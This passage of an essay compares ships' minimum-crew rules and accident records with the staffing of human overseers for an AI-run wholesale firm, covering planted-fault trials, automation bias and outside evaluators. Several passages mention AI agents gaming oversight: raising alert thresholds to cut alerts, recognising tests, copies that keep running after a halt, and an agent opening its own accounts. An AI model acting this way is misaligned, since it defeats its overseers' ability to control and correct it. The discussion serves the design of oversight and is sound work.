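An escalation plan fails if it calls people so often that they stop responding. The best-known example is from Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Before an explosion there in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast to read. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, classes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major fault as manageable.

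Ships' engine rooms have similar problems. In a statement to IMO in January 2026, IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers, listed floods of alarms, false or unimportant alarms, and alarms that stay on permanently. It blamed design and configuration, not the people on duty. It is probably right, because an operator can't choose how many alarms the system produces, though IMarEST does have an interest in defending engineers.

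The example firm could easily create this problem for itself. Suppose it lists 20,000 products and compares every price with the supplier's invoice every five minutes. That makes 240,000 comparisons an hour. If only one in 10,000 produces a false alert, perhaps because of a typing error on an invoice, the overseers get 24 false alerts an hour. At two minutes each, these take 48 minutes, as much time as the four ordinary cases. The overseers would soon learn that price alerts are almost always false, and would probably assume the real one was false too.

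The firm can avoid most of this load. If about 600 prices and invoices change each hour and the program compares only those, the same error rate produces one or two false alerts a day. A full nightly comparison would add about two more. The firm can also measure how often each kind of alert leads somebody to change something, and move the kinds that almost never do to a lower level.

Every such change risks removing an alert that would have mattered. On a ship, only the master can change the watch alarm's settings. The example firm could likewise let only the person in command change thresholds and call lists, and keep a record of each change. The agents should have no access to these settings, since an agent trying to reduce the number of alerts could do so by raising the threshold.

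## Testing the staffing before and after approval

The calculation for the example firm gave two overseers on duty and a reserve. It assumed that an overseer who opens a pricing alert will understand and fix the problem, in about 12 minutes on average. The firm can't know whether that is true until people have tried it, at night as well as during the day. Shipping companies face the same uncertainty about a proposed crew, and IMO's Code describes how they should gather evidence before and after approval.

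### The five approval steps

The company should talk to the Administration as early as possible and agree on how to judge the ship. IMO divides the process into five steps, which may overlap.

| Step | What the shipping company does | What the example firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Describes the operation and its main risks | Describe the agents' work and list the worst mistakes they could make |
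| 2. Preliminary design approval | Assesses the risks in detail, divides tasks between people and software, and writes a test plan | Propose a number of overseers and state which test results would show that it is too low |
| 3. Testing | Tests the individual systems, then the whole ship | Run the agents with extra people present and plant faults |
| 4. Final approval | Links each test result to the plan and the design | Have an outsider compare the results with the plan |
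| 5. Operation | Keeps to the conditions of the approval and reassesses changes | Test again whenever something important changes |

The company writes the test plan before it tests the ship, which makes it harder to pick a standard afterwards that makes the results look good. IMO wants the plan to cover unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states, and to ensure that the tests create no new hazards. Remote operators should take part in realistic tests before the ship gets its certificates. This is sensible because the people on the night shift may not know where to look when a system fails, even if the engineers who built it do.

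### Simulation, provisional certificates and drills

IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but it says that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". Kongsberg Maritime, which built the uncrewed Norwegian vessel Reach Remote 1, says the vessel occasionally had connection problems because seagulls were nesting on its satellite antennas. A simulation would probably not have included that problem. Andon Labs similarly found that its agents did worse in real shops than in a simulated vending business.

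A full-scale test means sending the ship to sea before it has final approval. The Code therefore lets an Administration issue a provisional certificate once the company has tested the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the tests to a stated period and area. The company should also add safeguards during the tests, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the one it eventually wants to use.

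According to IMO, some governments were unsure in May 2026 whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text makes the Administration, and therefore the flag state, responsible for issuing them.

The example firm could limit its own trial to three months and to brake parts. A trial with no end date can become permanent without anybody deciding that it should.

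If a ship has both a crew and remote operators, they should train together for emergencies and system failures. The ship's mandatory drills should also include the remote operations centre, as appropriate. At the example firm, a joint drill would include the overseers, the warehouse contractor and the director on call. A drill held only in the control room would not reveal, for example, that the warehouse had changed its night telephone number.

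### When a centre adds a second ship

Approval covers a particular arrangement. Under paragraph 6.4.2 of the Code's second part, if a change alters the concept of operations, the company should repeat the part of the risk assessment that the change affects, and the Administration may decide how much work that takes. So a centre approved for one ship may need a review when it adds a second.

This is the most useful provision in the approval chapter for anyone staffing an AI-run firm. An operator with one ship can give it full attention, so tests with one ship show little about what happens when a second ship needs help at the same moment. Massterly's centre in Horten likewise needed a new approval to go from one vessel per operator to two.

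Other changes require a new survey of the ship. These include major software updates that may affect a system's stability, repairs after a serious failure, and any change to the list of centres that may operate the ship. The company behind Reach Remote 1 hopes eventually to have centres in several time zones so that nobody works at night. For a ship under the Code, adding each new centre would require another survey.

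At the example firm, a second function could be the equivalent of a second ship. Overseers' success in supervising pricing alone doesn't show that they can supervise pricing and purchasing together. The firm should write down which changes end an approval, including new functions, higher limits for the agents and a new version of the underlying model.

### Yara Birkeland's moving deadline

Yara Birkeland, one of the ships in Massterly's three-ship trial, has kept its crew much longer than planned. Its owner, the fertilizer company Yara, first expected it to sail with a crew in 2018 and autonomously by 2020. The date for autonomy then moved to 2022, according to Maritime Business World. When the ship was about to enter service, Kongsberg announced a two-year test period before certification, which pointed to about 2024. After the ship had been in service for nearly eighteen months, the project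 leader hoped it would be autonomous within another two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*.

In March 2023 the ship completed its 11-nautical-mile route autonomously under human supervision, but a year later its crew had fallen only from five to three. Although technology was part of the reason, Yara blamed regulatory issues, and Kongsberg explained that the law required people on the bridge at all times.

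Bridge teams were still aboard when Massterly's trial began in February 2026, according to Workboat365. The trial began six years after the first target date for autonomy, and no later report describes the ship sailing without a crew.

Slow regulators may be partly to blame for this, but the first target was also set before the ship existed, when nobody had test results to base it on. A firm should avoid budgeting for a staff cut on a fixed date. If it has already given half its overseers notice for June, its managers will find it hard to accept a bad test result in May.

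### Reach Remote 1 and its support vessel

Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre vessel that inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. It has never needed a crew aboard for its commercial work, but from April 2025, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), a support vessel accompanied it so that people could watch while others controlled it remotely. The Norwegian Maritime Authority required extensive reports and risk assessments before it let the company stop using the support vessel, and the classification society DNV provided technical validation. Reach Remote 1 first sailed without the support vessel on 11 October 2025.

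The ship had only temporary permission until February 2026, when it received its full certificate about ten months after operations began, as announced in Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). British regulators then accepted the Norwegian certification for work in UK waters, relying partly on DNV's surveys, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Norway had followed an older IMO guideline on approving unconventional designs, and the Code's approval process is based on the same guideline.

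Reach Subsea says its people proved that Reach Remote 1 is at least as safe as a crewed vessel. Its announcements give no count of near misses or emergency interventions, so outsiders can't check this. They also omit the number of people working ashore. Reach Remote 1 is good evidence that a regulator will approve a vessel with nobody aboard, but it doesn't show how few people can run one.

### An empty bridge in the open ocean

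A project announced in June 2026 would let the crew of a large ore carrier leave the bridge unattended in the open ocean, where traffic is light. The Korean companies Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Polaris Shipping are working on it with the classification society ABS. Avikus expects unattended bridges to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

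Polaris plans to use data from the ship, including how quickly its crew responds, to decide when someone must be on the bridge. If an officer takes ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and another ship is approaching at a combined speed of 30 knots, the two ships will be five nautical miles closer by the time the officer can act. The alarm therefore has to go off well before the other ship is five miles away, because the officer also needs time to turn.

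This is still a study, but the approach would suit a firm that wants fewer people at night. The example firm could leave its control room empty while the agents sell from stock at prices a person has checked, and call somebody back before the agents change prices or buy anything. It would first have to measure how long people really take to come back.

### What the experience-building phase should record

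IMO's experience-building phase is meant to test the Code itself, and governments and industry groups disagree about what data to collect. Japan proposed a standard feedback form. One Sea also wants standard data, along with strict deadlines and a record of barriers to new technology, so that the mandatory Code arrives on time. Other delegations thought good rules mattered more than the 2030 target. Some asked for evidence on the human element and on the skills of masters and remote operators, while others worried about the burden of reporting, especially for developing countries.

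A more basic risk is that companies will report only their successes. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, Shahbakhsh warns that evidence from narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence. She wants reports to include near misses, failed transfers of control and procedures that did not work. Each report should also state who was aboard, who was ashore, where the master was and whether anyone was unsure who had control.

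A regulator would need those details to compare crews of different sizes. Recording them would take time, and a company looking for customers has little reason to volunteer that a handover failed. How much companies report will therefore depend largely on whether governments require it.

Even with good data, someone has to decide what counts as proof. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, the engineer Liam Talbot argues that a lot of work remains to get from a goal in the Code to showing that a particular system meets it. He wants companies to be able to trace each requirement to the evidence that it has been met and to whoever accepts that evidence.

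The safety committee plans to have a working group draft a framework for the phase, a reporting template and database specifications at its session in mid-December 2026, so there was no outcome to report as of early December.

### Planting faults in a firm

An AI-run firm can start with more people than it expects to need, as Reach Subsea did with its support vessel. Suppose the example firm has four overseers in the building. If all four share the work, the trial won't show whether two could manage alone. It would be better for two to do all the work while the other two watch from another room and step in only if a fault has gone on for 20 minutes. Two extra posts for ten weeks require a little over two person-years of work, but they let the firm find out safely if two overseers are too few.

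During the trial, somebody outside the shift plants faults without warning. These might include a brake disc listed at a tenth of its price, an invoice with a fraudster's bank details, and an order for 500 unneeded parts. Each fault should look real to the overseers but be unable to do harm, so customers shouldn't be able to buy the underpriced disc. AI agents sometimes recognise tests, so the person planting a fault should imitate an agent's mistake instead of trying to provoke one.

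The faults should come at random times. A normal office week covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so about three-quarters of the tests would fall outside office hours. Some faults should come after hours of quiet and others when the queue is full. Some should trigger no alert, because a warning made a large difference in the ferry experiment, and a firm that tests only with alerts won't learn what its overseers notice without them.

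Timing starts when the fault is introduced. The firm should record when an alert went out, when somebody opened it, when that person decided what to do and when the harm would have stopped. A pricing error counts as a miss if the two overseers have not stopped it within 25 minutes, the firm's limit, or if the observers had to step in. Freezing the wrong product is also a miss, even if an overseer opened the alert within ten seconds.

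The firm should rehearse a halt separately, by actually stopping the agents. It measures the time from the order until the last agent stops, lists the unfinished tasks, and then restarts the agents in the planned order. If a closed shop loses 50 euros a minute, a 20-minute rehearsal costs 1,000 euros. OpenAI's training run in September 2026 should have stopped automatically but did not. A rehearsal is a cheap way to discover a fault like that.

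### How little 30 successes prove

Suppose the overseers catch all 30 planted faults. It is tempting to conclude that they miss nothing, but they may simply have been lucky. If they miss a share p of faults, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

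p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a team catches every fault in 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. A team with that miss rate would still get through 30 trials without a miss 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound, in this case 10%.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed at three trials a week |
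|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Under 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | About 20 weeks |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 2 years |

Thirty good results don't rule out a miss rate of 9.5%. If the firm has 50 serious faults a year, that rate would mean nobody stops almost five of them in time.

The first row of the table shows the risk of spreading the trials too thinly. If the firm divides its 30 faults equally among the six functions its agents perform, each function gets only five, and the overseers could be missing almost half of all faulty payments without the test revealing it. Individuals are also tested too little, because eleven people working in pairs would each be on duty for only five or six of the 30 faults. The result therefore describes the team as a whole and hides a weak member.

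The trials are also not fully independent. After the first few, the overseers know that somebody is planting faults and probably watch more closely than they will a year later. Planting a few faults every month for as long as the firm operates would help with this and show whether the overseers' attention is fading.

A team that is doing as well as planned can also fail a test that allows no misses. By the earlier calculation, two overseers who withdraw a product before investigating still exceed the time limit in 4% of cases, so they have only a 29% chance of completing 30 trials without a miss. The firm could allow one miss, but it would then need 46 trials to show that the miss rate is below 10%. It has to choose between these rules before the trials start, because a manager who has just seen a miss will be tempted to call it an exception.

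New models make this harder. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the firm has time for about 39 trials on each version and will never reach 299. Some of the evidence still applies after a change of model, since the overseers and their screens stay the same, but the new model may make mistakes that nobody has thought to plant in a test. For rare, very expensive faults, the firm can't rely on tests of its overseers and needs an automatic hold or a cap on the possible loss.

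The firm can then reduce its staff one step at a time. After ten weeks and 30 trials without a miss, it might replace the two observers with one reserve who is awake and in the building. After another stated period, it might let the reserve be on call at home. Either step should be easy to reverse, so the firm shouldn't dismiss the observers as soon as they leave the room.

### Who plays the Administration's part

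A shipping company that would save money by employing a smaller crew needs someone else to approve its proposal. A manager of an AI-run firm who plants the test faults, judges the results and then cuts staff has a reason to plant faults that are easy to catch. Someone else should choose the faults and have the power to refuse the cuts.

The largest AI developers have begun to give outsiders internal access, though for a different purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

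OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements solve part of the problem, because an evaluator working inside the company can see failures that would never appear in an announcement. But the developers agreed to them voluntarily and had a say in their terms. A flag state can stop a ship from sailing by withholding its certificate, while an evaluator whose main power is to publish must rely on others to act on the report. These evaluators examine AI developers, so a wholesaler that rents its agents can't expect METR to check its night shift.

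The example firm's best substitute may be its insurer, which would pay for some of the damage caused by having too few overseers. The policy could state the minimum number on duty, let the insurer plant faults whenever it chooses, and require the insurer's consent before the firm removes a post or adds a function. An insurer might still accept too few overseers in return for a high premium, and it has little reason to care about losses the policy doesn't cover. If the agents' mistakes could injure people who have no contract with the firm, such as drivers with faulty brakes, somebody who answers to the public should also have a say.

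## How minimum crews fail in practice

A crew can pass its tests and still be too small, because busy people drop the tasks that nobody misses right away. Decades of accident reports describe ships whose crews met the legal minimum. Many of these reports involve a small cargo ship at night with a single officer on the bridge.

### Britain's bridge watchkeeping study

After a series of very similar accidents, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed its own past cases. Its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) covers accidents between 1994 and 2003 involving merchant ships of more than 500 gross tonnage that were under way without a pilot. The study draws on 66 investigation reports, according to Akhtar (2014).

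A third of groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. A third of nighttime accidents involved a lone watchkeeper, and two-thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

Of 23 ships that ran aground, 11 did so between midnight and six in the morning, and fatigue contributed to nine of those cases. Eight of the nine were nearly identical. The ship had only two watchkeeping officers, nobody was keeping a lookout, the autopilot was steering, the watch alarm was missing or off, and the officer had fallen asleep.

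These figures cover only accidents. Without knowing how many ships sailed safely with two watchkeepers, we can't tell how much a third would reduce the risk. But the hours alone are reason to expect trouble. If a master and a mate alternate six hours on and six hours off, each stands 84 hours of watch in a week at sea. The rules on rest allow at most 91 hours of work a week, which leaves each of them at most one hour a day for paperwork, drills and anything that goes wrong.

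MAIB recommended that every merchant ship above 500 gross tonnage have at least two watchkeeping officers besides the master, unless it was exempt for limited local work. Each of the three could then stand watch for eight hours a day instead of twelve. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency took the proposal to the EU and IMO, but too few governments supported it. By June 2013, MAIB had investigated 12 more groundings in which a tired watchkeeper fell asleep. Nine of those watchkeepers had been working six hours on and six off.

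Governments did agree on a safeguard that costs much less than an officer. In June 2009 IMO adopted rules that made the bridge watch alarm compulsory in stages. MAIB (2023) counted 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts it had completed since then. In 20 of them, an officer was alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, the alarm was disabled, or both. MAIB found that some crews saw the alarm as an unnecessary nuisance. The alarm doesn't take over any of the crew's work, and a tired crew can switch it off.

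### The grounding of Danio

At 3.30 a.m. on 16 March 2013, the cargo ship Danio ran aground at 8 knots in the Farne Islands, a nature reserve off north-east England. The chief officer, alone on the bridge, had sat down on a sofa to put in eye drops, leaned back and fallen asleep. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014) concludes that he probably fell asleep within the first hour of his watch, which began at 11 p.m. An awake officer could have seen the islands' lighthouse for almost three hours.

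Danio had six people aboard, the number on its safe manning certificate. Only the master and the chief officer kept navigation watches, six hours on and six off. The ship had called at ten ports in six weeks. The chief officer also supervised the cargo in port, and worked 17 hours two days before the grounding.

The owners had installed a watch alarm on the ship eight months earlier. It worked, but it was always off. The crew left the key to its settings in the panel, and neither officer could remember the alarm ever being in use. The law did not yet require one on a ship of that size, though the company's own risk assessment called for it.

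The same assessment called for a lookout. A notice on the bridge named a seaman and the cook as the night lookouts, although the cook wasn't qualified for the job. Nobody ever kept the lookout. MAIB's 2023 review found crews putting daily maintenance ahead of a lookout at night, which may explain why. A seaman who is on lookout until six in the morning needs to rest and can't start maintenance work at eight.

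The owner's representative had audited the ship 23 days before the grounding and found nothing wrong, evidently without comparing the documents with what the crew did at night. Danio was stuck for 12 days and damaged a propeller and a rudder, but spilled no oil.

Similar accidents still happen. In May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch (Schuler, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*, 2025), and an inspection confirmed that the watch alarm was off (The Maritime Executive, *Norway confirms bridge alarms were turned off before boxship grounded*, 2025). The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours (Cardiff University, *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*). There were 16 people aboard, so a larger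 crew does not help if only one of them is on the bridge.

A second person can also be away when needed. On the cargo ship Kairit, the chief officer sent a seaman on a routine safety check and then fell asleep. The master came up to find alarms ringing and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the Danish coast, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by MSIU, Malta's accident investigators. The ship's watch alarm was off too.

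### The dispute over a lone lookout at night

In the 1990s, governments argued about whether modern ships needed a second person on the bridge after dark. In 1991, the IMO allowed trials in which the officer of the watch was the only lookout at night. About thirty ships took part, and the initial results indicated "at least the same degree of safety" as the usual arrangement, according to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC/Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*.

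Several governments objected anyway. IMO dropped the trials under pressure, then revived them with an end date of late 1997, according to MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*. A June 1996 circular called on governments to discontinue them indefinitely.

The results were weaker evidence than they sound. Even if thirty ships had each sailed for a year without a serious accident, the true rate could have been almost one accident a year for every ten ships, by the same arithmetic as for thirty planted faults. So the trials couldn't settle the question, and IMO kept the older practice.

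The STCW convention's watchkeeping code lets the officer on watch be the sole lookout by day, if conditions are good enough, but not by night. The wording only implies the night ban, as MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between Bruce Stone and Loverval* (2001) points out.

Germany, the Netherlands and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, reopened the dispute in 2023. They wanted to allow trials with a lone lookout again, because new detection technology might see better than a person. A Dutch shipowners' representative added that a seaman who isn't needed at night can help during the day, which would reduce stress. According to IMO, opponents objected that nobody yet knew how reliable the new equipment was, and that a trial should have extra people on the bridge. The safety committee was divided, and a sub-committee was due to take up the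 matter as a priority in February 2025. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025) mentions no decision, so the ban seems to stand.

A lookout also keeps the officer company, which a camera can't do even if it spots a fishing boat sooner than a seaman would. In 1998 Britain told IMO that there was "no doubt" that the lack of a lookout had contributed to watchkeepers falling asleep in a series of accidents. The officer who ran the cargo ship Fri Ocean aground in 2013 fell asleep largely from lack of stimulation, according to MAIB's *Grounding of Fri Ocean* (2013). If the example firm replaces its second overseer with a program that checks prices, it may catch more pricing errors, but the remaining overseer may still fall asleep.

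### Falsified rest records

A crew can falsify the rest records that should reveal it is too small. The crew of the ship Danio entered their hours in a spreadsheet that turned a cell red if they broke the limits. They then changed the hours until no cells were red, reducing the chief officer's 17 hours of work to 14, and sent the spreadsheet to the office. Port inspectors had found false records on the same ship in 2009.

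*Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), a World Maritime University study, analysed 6,304 responses to an online survey of seafarers. Respondents worked an average of 74.9 hours a week. Some 88.3% exceeded the limits on working hours at least once a month, and 64.3% sometimes adjusted their records when they did. 87.6% saw an imbalance between the workload and the size of the crew.

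Seafarers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and a transport workers' charity paid for the study. But people seldom say they falsified records when they didn't, and Bhatia and colleagues cite older surveys of British and Latvian seafarers with similar results.

Software has not solved the problem. Of those who used it to record their hours, 93.6% said it warned them about breaches, but some earlier studies found that such warnings seemed to prompt people to change the record. This is plausible because the warning shows exactly which entry to change.

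Seafarers most often adjusted records to avoid findings during an inspection (80.2%) or problems with the company (75.0%). Only half of the seafarers reported breaches to their company, and companies responded by adding crew in just 22.4% of cases.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a crew is rested. If everyone who admits to adjusting records did so every month, about 85% of the clean records would be false. The true share is lower, because many people adjust their records only sometimes. The falsified records also mislead whoever next reviews the size of the crew, because they make six people appear to be coping.

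An earlier study by the same university blamed the false records on "insufficient safe manning levels", according to Nautilus Federation's *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk* (2020). The federation represents maritime unions, which have an interest in larger crews. IMO began new work on fatigue and hours of rest in February 2026, according to BIMCO's *HTW 12* (2026).

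### Why flag states accept small crews

Danio belonged to a German company but flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. Shipowners can choose among many registries, some of which accept ships from almost anywhere and earn fees from them. If one registry required a third watchkeeping officer on ships like Danio, the owner would have to pay for that post all year, while competitors under other flags would not. If the owner then moved the ship to another registry, the first registry would lose its fees and the ship would still sail with two watchkeepers.

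A flag state that thinks a crew is too small therefore gains little by acting alone. An international rule would solve this, but the governments that compete for ships would have to agree to it.

Competition is probably not the only reason. For coastal voyages, Britain's guidance set the same minimum crew as Antigua and Barbuda's. MAIB suggests that this minimum may date from a time when coastal ships spent longer in port and their officers had less to do with the cargo. Even if nobody lowers a minimum, it can become too low as the crew's work grows.

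Countries can inspect any ship that visits their ports, whatever its flag. This limits how far flag states can compete by accepting smaller crews, but inspectors who rely on rest records will miss a lot. Insurers could compete in the same way if they approve the number of overseers at an AI-run firm, because the firm can look for another insurer that accepts fewer. The firm's board should want to know whether a previous insurer asked for more people.

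Shipowners can reply that automation has reduced the work. A very large oil tanker that once needed 40 to 50 people may now sail with 22, according to Akhtar. If a machine does a task reliably, there's no reason to keep paying a person to do it.

The argument holds only for the tasks the machine has taken over. Danio's autopilot replaced the person at the wheel, but someone still had to watch for rocks and supervise the loading of 1,500 tonnes of timber. Better technology hasn't obviously made up for this, since collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of falling in 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, citing MAIB. Before an AI-run firm removes a post, its task allocation summary should show who or what will take over each of that person's tasks.

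### People who approve without checking

An overseer of AI agents can be fully awake and still fail by approving whatever appears on the screen. Experiments on automation bias have shown this for decades. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments could not. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

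In a follow-up study published in 2000, pairs made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. This suggests that a firm may not catch more mistakes just by having two overseers look at the same screen.

Expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists did not classify the same images without a suggestion, so the fall may overstate the effect of the bias.

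For AI agents, the best evidence comes from programming. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of single actions in Claude Code earlier in 2026 and 97% most recently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But approval rates don't measure how many approvals were mistakes.

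Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which testers decided whether to approve requests that included a planted dangerous command. They caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software blog. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval by default, and testers may have had less at stake than people working on their own computers. But even if a more realistic test doubled the 13.6% catch rate, manual approval would still not be a good safeguard.

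If people reviewed only what the automated check had let through, and caught the same share, they would stop about 16 of the remaining 116 dangerous commands. They might do better, because they would see far fewer requests and have more time for each.

At the example firm, an overseer who handles two cases and checks 12 sampled decisions an hour makes 50 judgements in about three and a half hours. Programmers often approve requests within seconds, so their attention may fade faster than an overseer's. But the firm could have its overseers swap between handling cases and checking decisions every two hours, and see whether they miss fewer planted faults late in the shift.

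### Signs a manager or inspector can measure

No single number shows whether overseers are still overseeing. The table lists five that the example firm could collect.

| Sign | Worrying result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Many approvals take less time than it takes to read the case | An overseer can open a case and fetch a coffee; some cases really do take two seconds |
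| Share of proposals rejected | It falls towards zero, or drops late in a shift | Good agents also give people little to reject |
| Planted faults missed | More misses than the staffing plan allows | Overseers may learn to recognise the planted faults |
| Hours worked | People regularly exceed their planned 35 hours a week on post | Records can be false or omit a second job; a rested person can still be bored |
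| Unanswered alarms | Alarms wait longer, or more of them reach the reserve | None at all may mean that the alarm is off, or that people acknowledge without reading |

The firm should look at the fastest approval times, not the average. If an overseer approves nine purchase orders in 5 seconds each and leaves the tenth open for 20 minutes, the average is just over two minutes, which suggests careful review. A minimum time on screen would not help much, because people would learn to wait before they click.

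The share of proposals an overseer rejects shows little about how well they catch mistakes unless faults are planted among the proposals. Suppose the agents propose 1,000 purchases a month and 20 are mistakes. An overseer who catches 18 of them rejects 1.8% of the proposals. If the agents get worse and make 120 mistakes, an overseer who catches only 15% of them also rejects 18 proposals. Planted faults would reveal the difference, because the first overseer would catch about 90% of them and the second about 15%. A rejection target would make matters worse, because people would reject harmless proposals to meet it.

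Overseers' hours can rise even if nobody decides to cut staff. If three of the example firm's 11 or so overseers leave and nobody replaces them, the roster would still show two on every shift, but the remaining eight would have to average almost 50 hours a week on post, not counting handovers and training.

An inspector should therefore compare each record with another that the overseers didn't write. The cargo log from Perth would have contradicted the chief officer's rest record on Danio. At the example firm, the inspector could compare the roster with login times, and the list of alarms that overseers answered with the list of alarms that the system sent. If both lists are empty, the inspector can set off a test alarm.

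Some signs are visible only on a visit, preferably at night. Anyone who had visited Danio's bridge after dark could have seen that it had no lookout and that the watch alarm was off, with its key in the panel. In a control room, the equivalents might be a muted loudspeaker, two overseers sharing one password, or a script that clicks "approve".

Overseers will hide long hours, backlogs and fatigue if reporting them gets them into trouble. CHIRP's *OOW asleep on watch!* describes an officer who regularly slept through morning watches and relied on navigational alarms. Several crew members saw this over a week, and the case came to light through CHIRP's confidential reporting scheme. A firm can set up a similar scheme, and it should respond to reports of excessive hours or unread approvals by adding people or reducing the work. If it reprimands the people who report, the next month's figures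 will probably look better, but the overseers will be just as tired.

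## Where an AI-run firm differs from a ship

Tired overseers probably miss things much as tired ship's officers do, but the AI agents they watch differ more from a ship. A ship is one object that usually moves slowly enough for people to react. It follows published rules, and its navigation system steers the same way whether or not an inspector is aboard. A firm's agents may have none of these properties, and each difference affects how many overseers the firm needs or what they should do.

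### Agents that multiply

IMO can tie a minimum crew to each ship because ships are easy to count and slow to build. A company that orders another ship has time to plan its staffing. But a firm can copy an AI agent in seconds. The copies can run in several data centres at once, and some may keep running after an overseer believes they have all stopped.

Limits on individual agents offer little protection if the number of agents can grow. Suppose each purchasing agent at the example firm may spend 2,000 euros an hour without approval. Ten agents can spend 20,000 euros an hour. If the firm adds thirty more, all forty can together spend 80,000 euros an hour without anyone raising a limit.

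A firm still has a boundary, which is access to the things its agents need, such as the bank account and the web shop. If the firm caps all purchasing from the account at 20,000 euros an hour, the agents can't spend more than that, however many copies are running. An overseer who blocks the account also stops purchases by copies nobody knew about. These controls fail if agents can open their own accounts, as Mona did with the café's wholesalers, so opening an account should require a person's approval.

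The firm's staffing document should therefore state how many decisions an hour the overseers can cover, and the total value of those decisions. Anyone who wants to exceed these figures should first have to review the number of overseers.

### Seconds instead of minutes

Suppose a purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and places a 300-euro order every second. In 17 seconds it commits 5,000 euros, the most the example firm will accept from a pricing error. No number of overseers is enough if they have to finish responding before the harm becomes unacceptable.

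But unlike a ship in a strong current, a firm can choose how fast its agents act. If the ordering system accepts only one order a minute, the same loop would take 17 minutes to commit 5,000 euros. Two overseers who stop a fault before investigating it take about nine minutes on average.

Slowing the agents does little harm in purchasing, where deliveries don't arrive until the next day anyway. A firm that trades shares could lose its business if it slowed its agents. Its people can only set limits in advance and let software enforce them, so it needs staff who can design and test those limits more than it needs a large night shift.

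### Faults that stay out of sight

A ship's operators soon notice a collision, but a firm may take months to notice a fraud or a slow change in its agents' behaviour. The example firm's operational envelope allows price changes of up to 10% a day. A price that rises by 0.1% a day stays well within that limit but is 44% higher after a year.

Ships can drift unnoticed too. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, because its GPS antenna cable had come loose more than a day earlier. The grounding revealed the error. If a firm's agents gradually come to favour one expensive supplier, the firm may overpay for years without any such event to reveal it.

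People are poor at spotting faults that look like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some had made only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents as they work, because reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and testing beforehand can't cover every way an agent can fail. This is a good reason not to rely on final checks alone. But live supervision can also miss gradual changes, since an overseer who watches prices in real time won't notice a rise of 0.1% a day.

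To catch slow changes, someone has to compare this month's prices and suppliers with those of a year ago. Accountants have long done similar work, and it takes a few days a month in office hours rather than round-the-clock staffing. That person should report to a director, since the overseers may have approved the changes themselves. The firm should also keep its logs much longer than the IMO's 30-day minimum for ships, at least until someone has audited the year's accounts.

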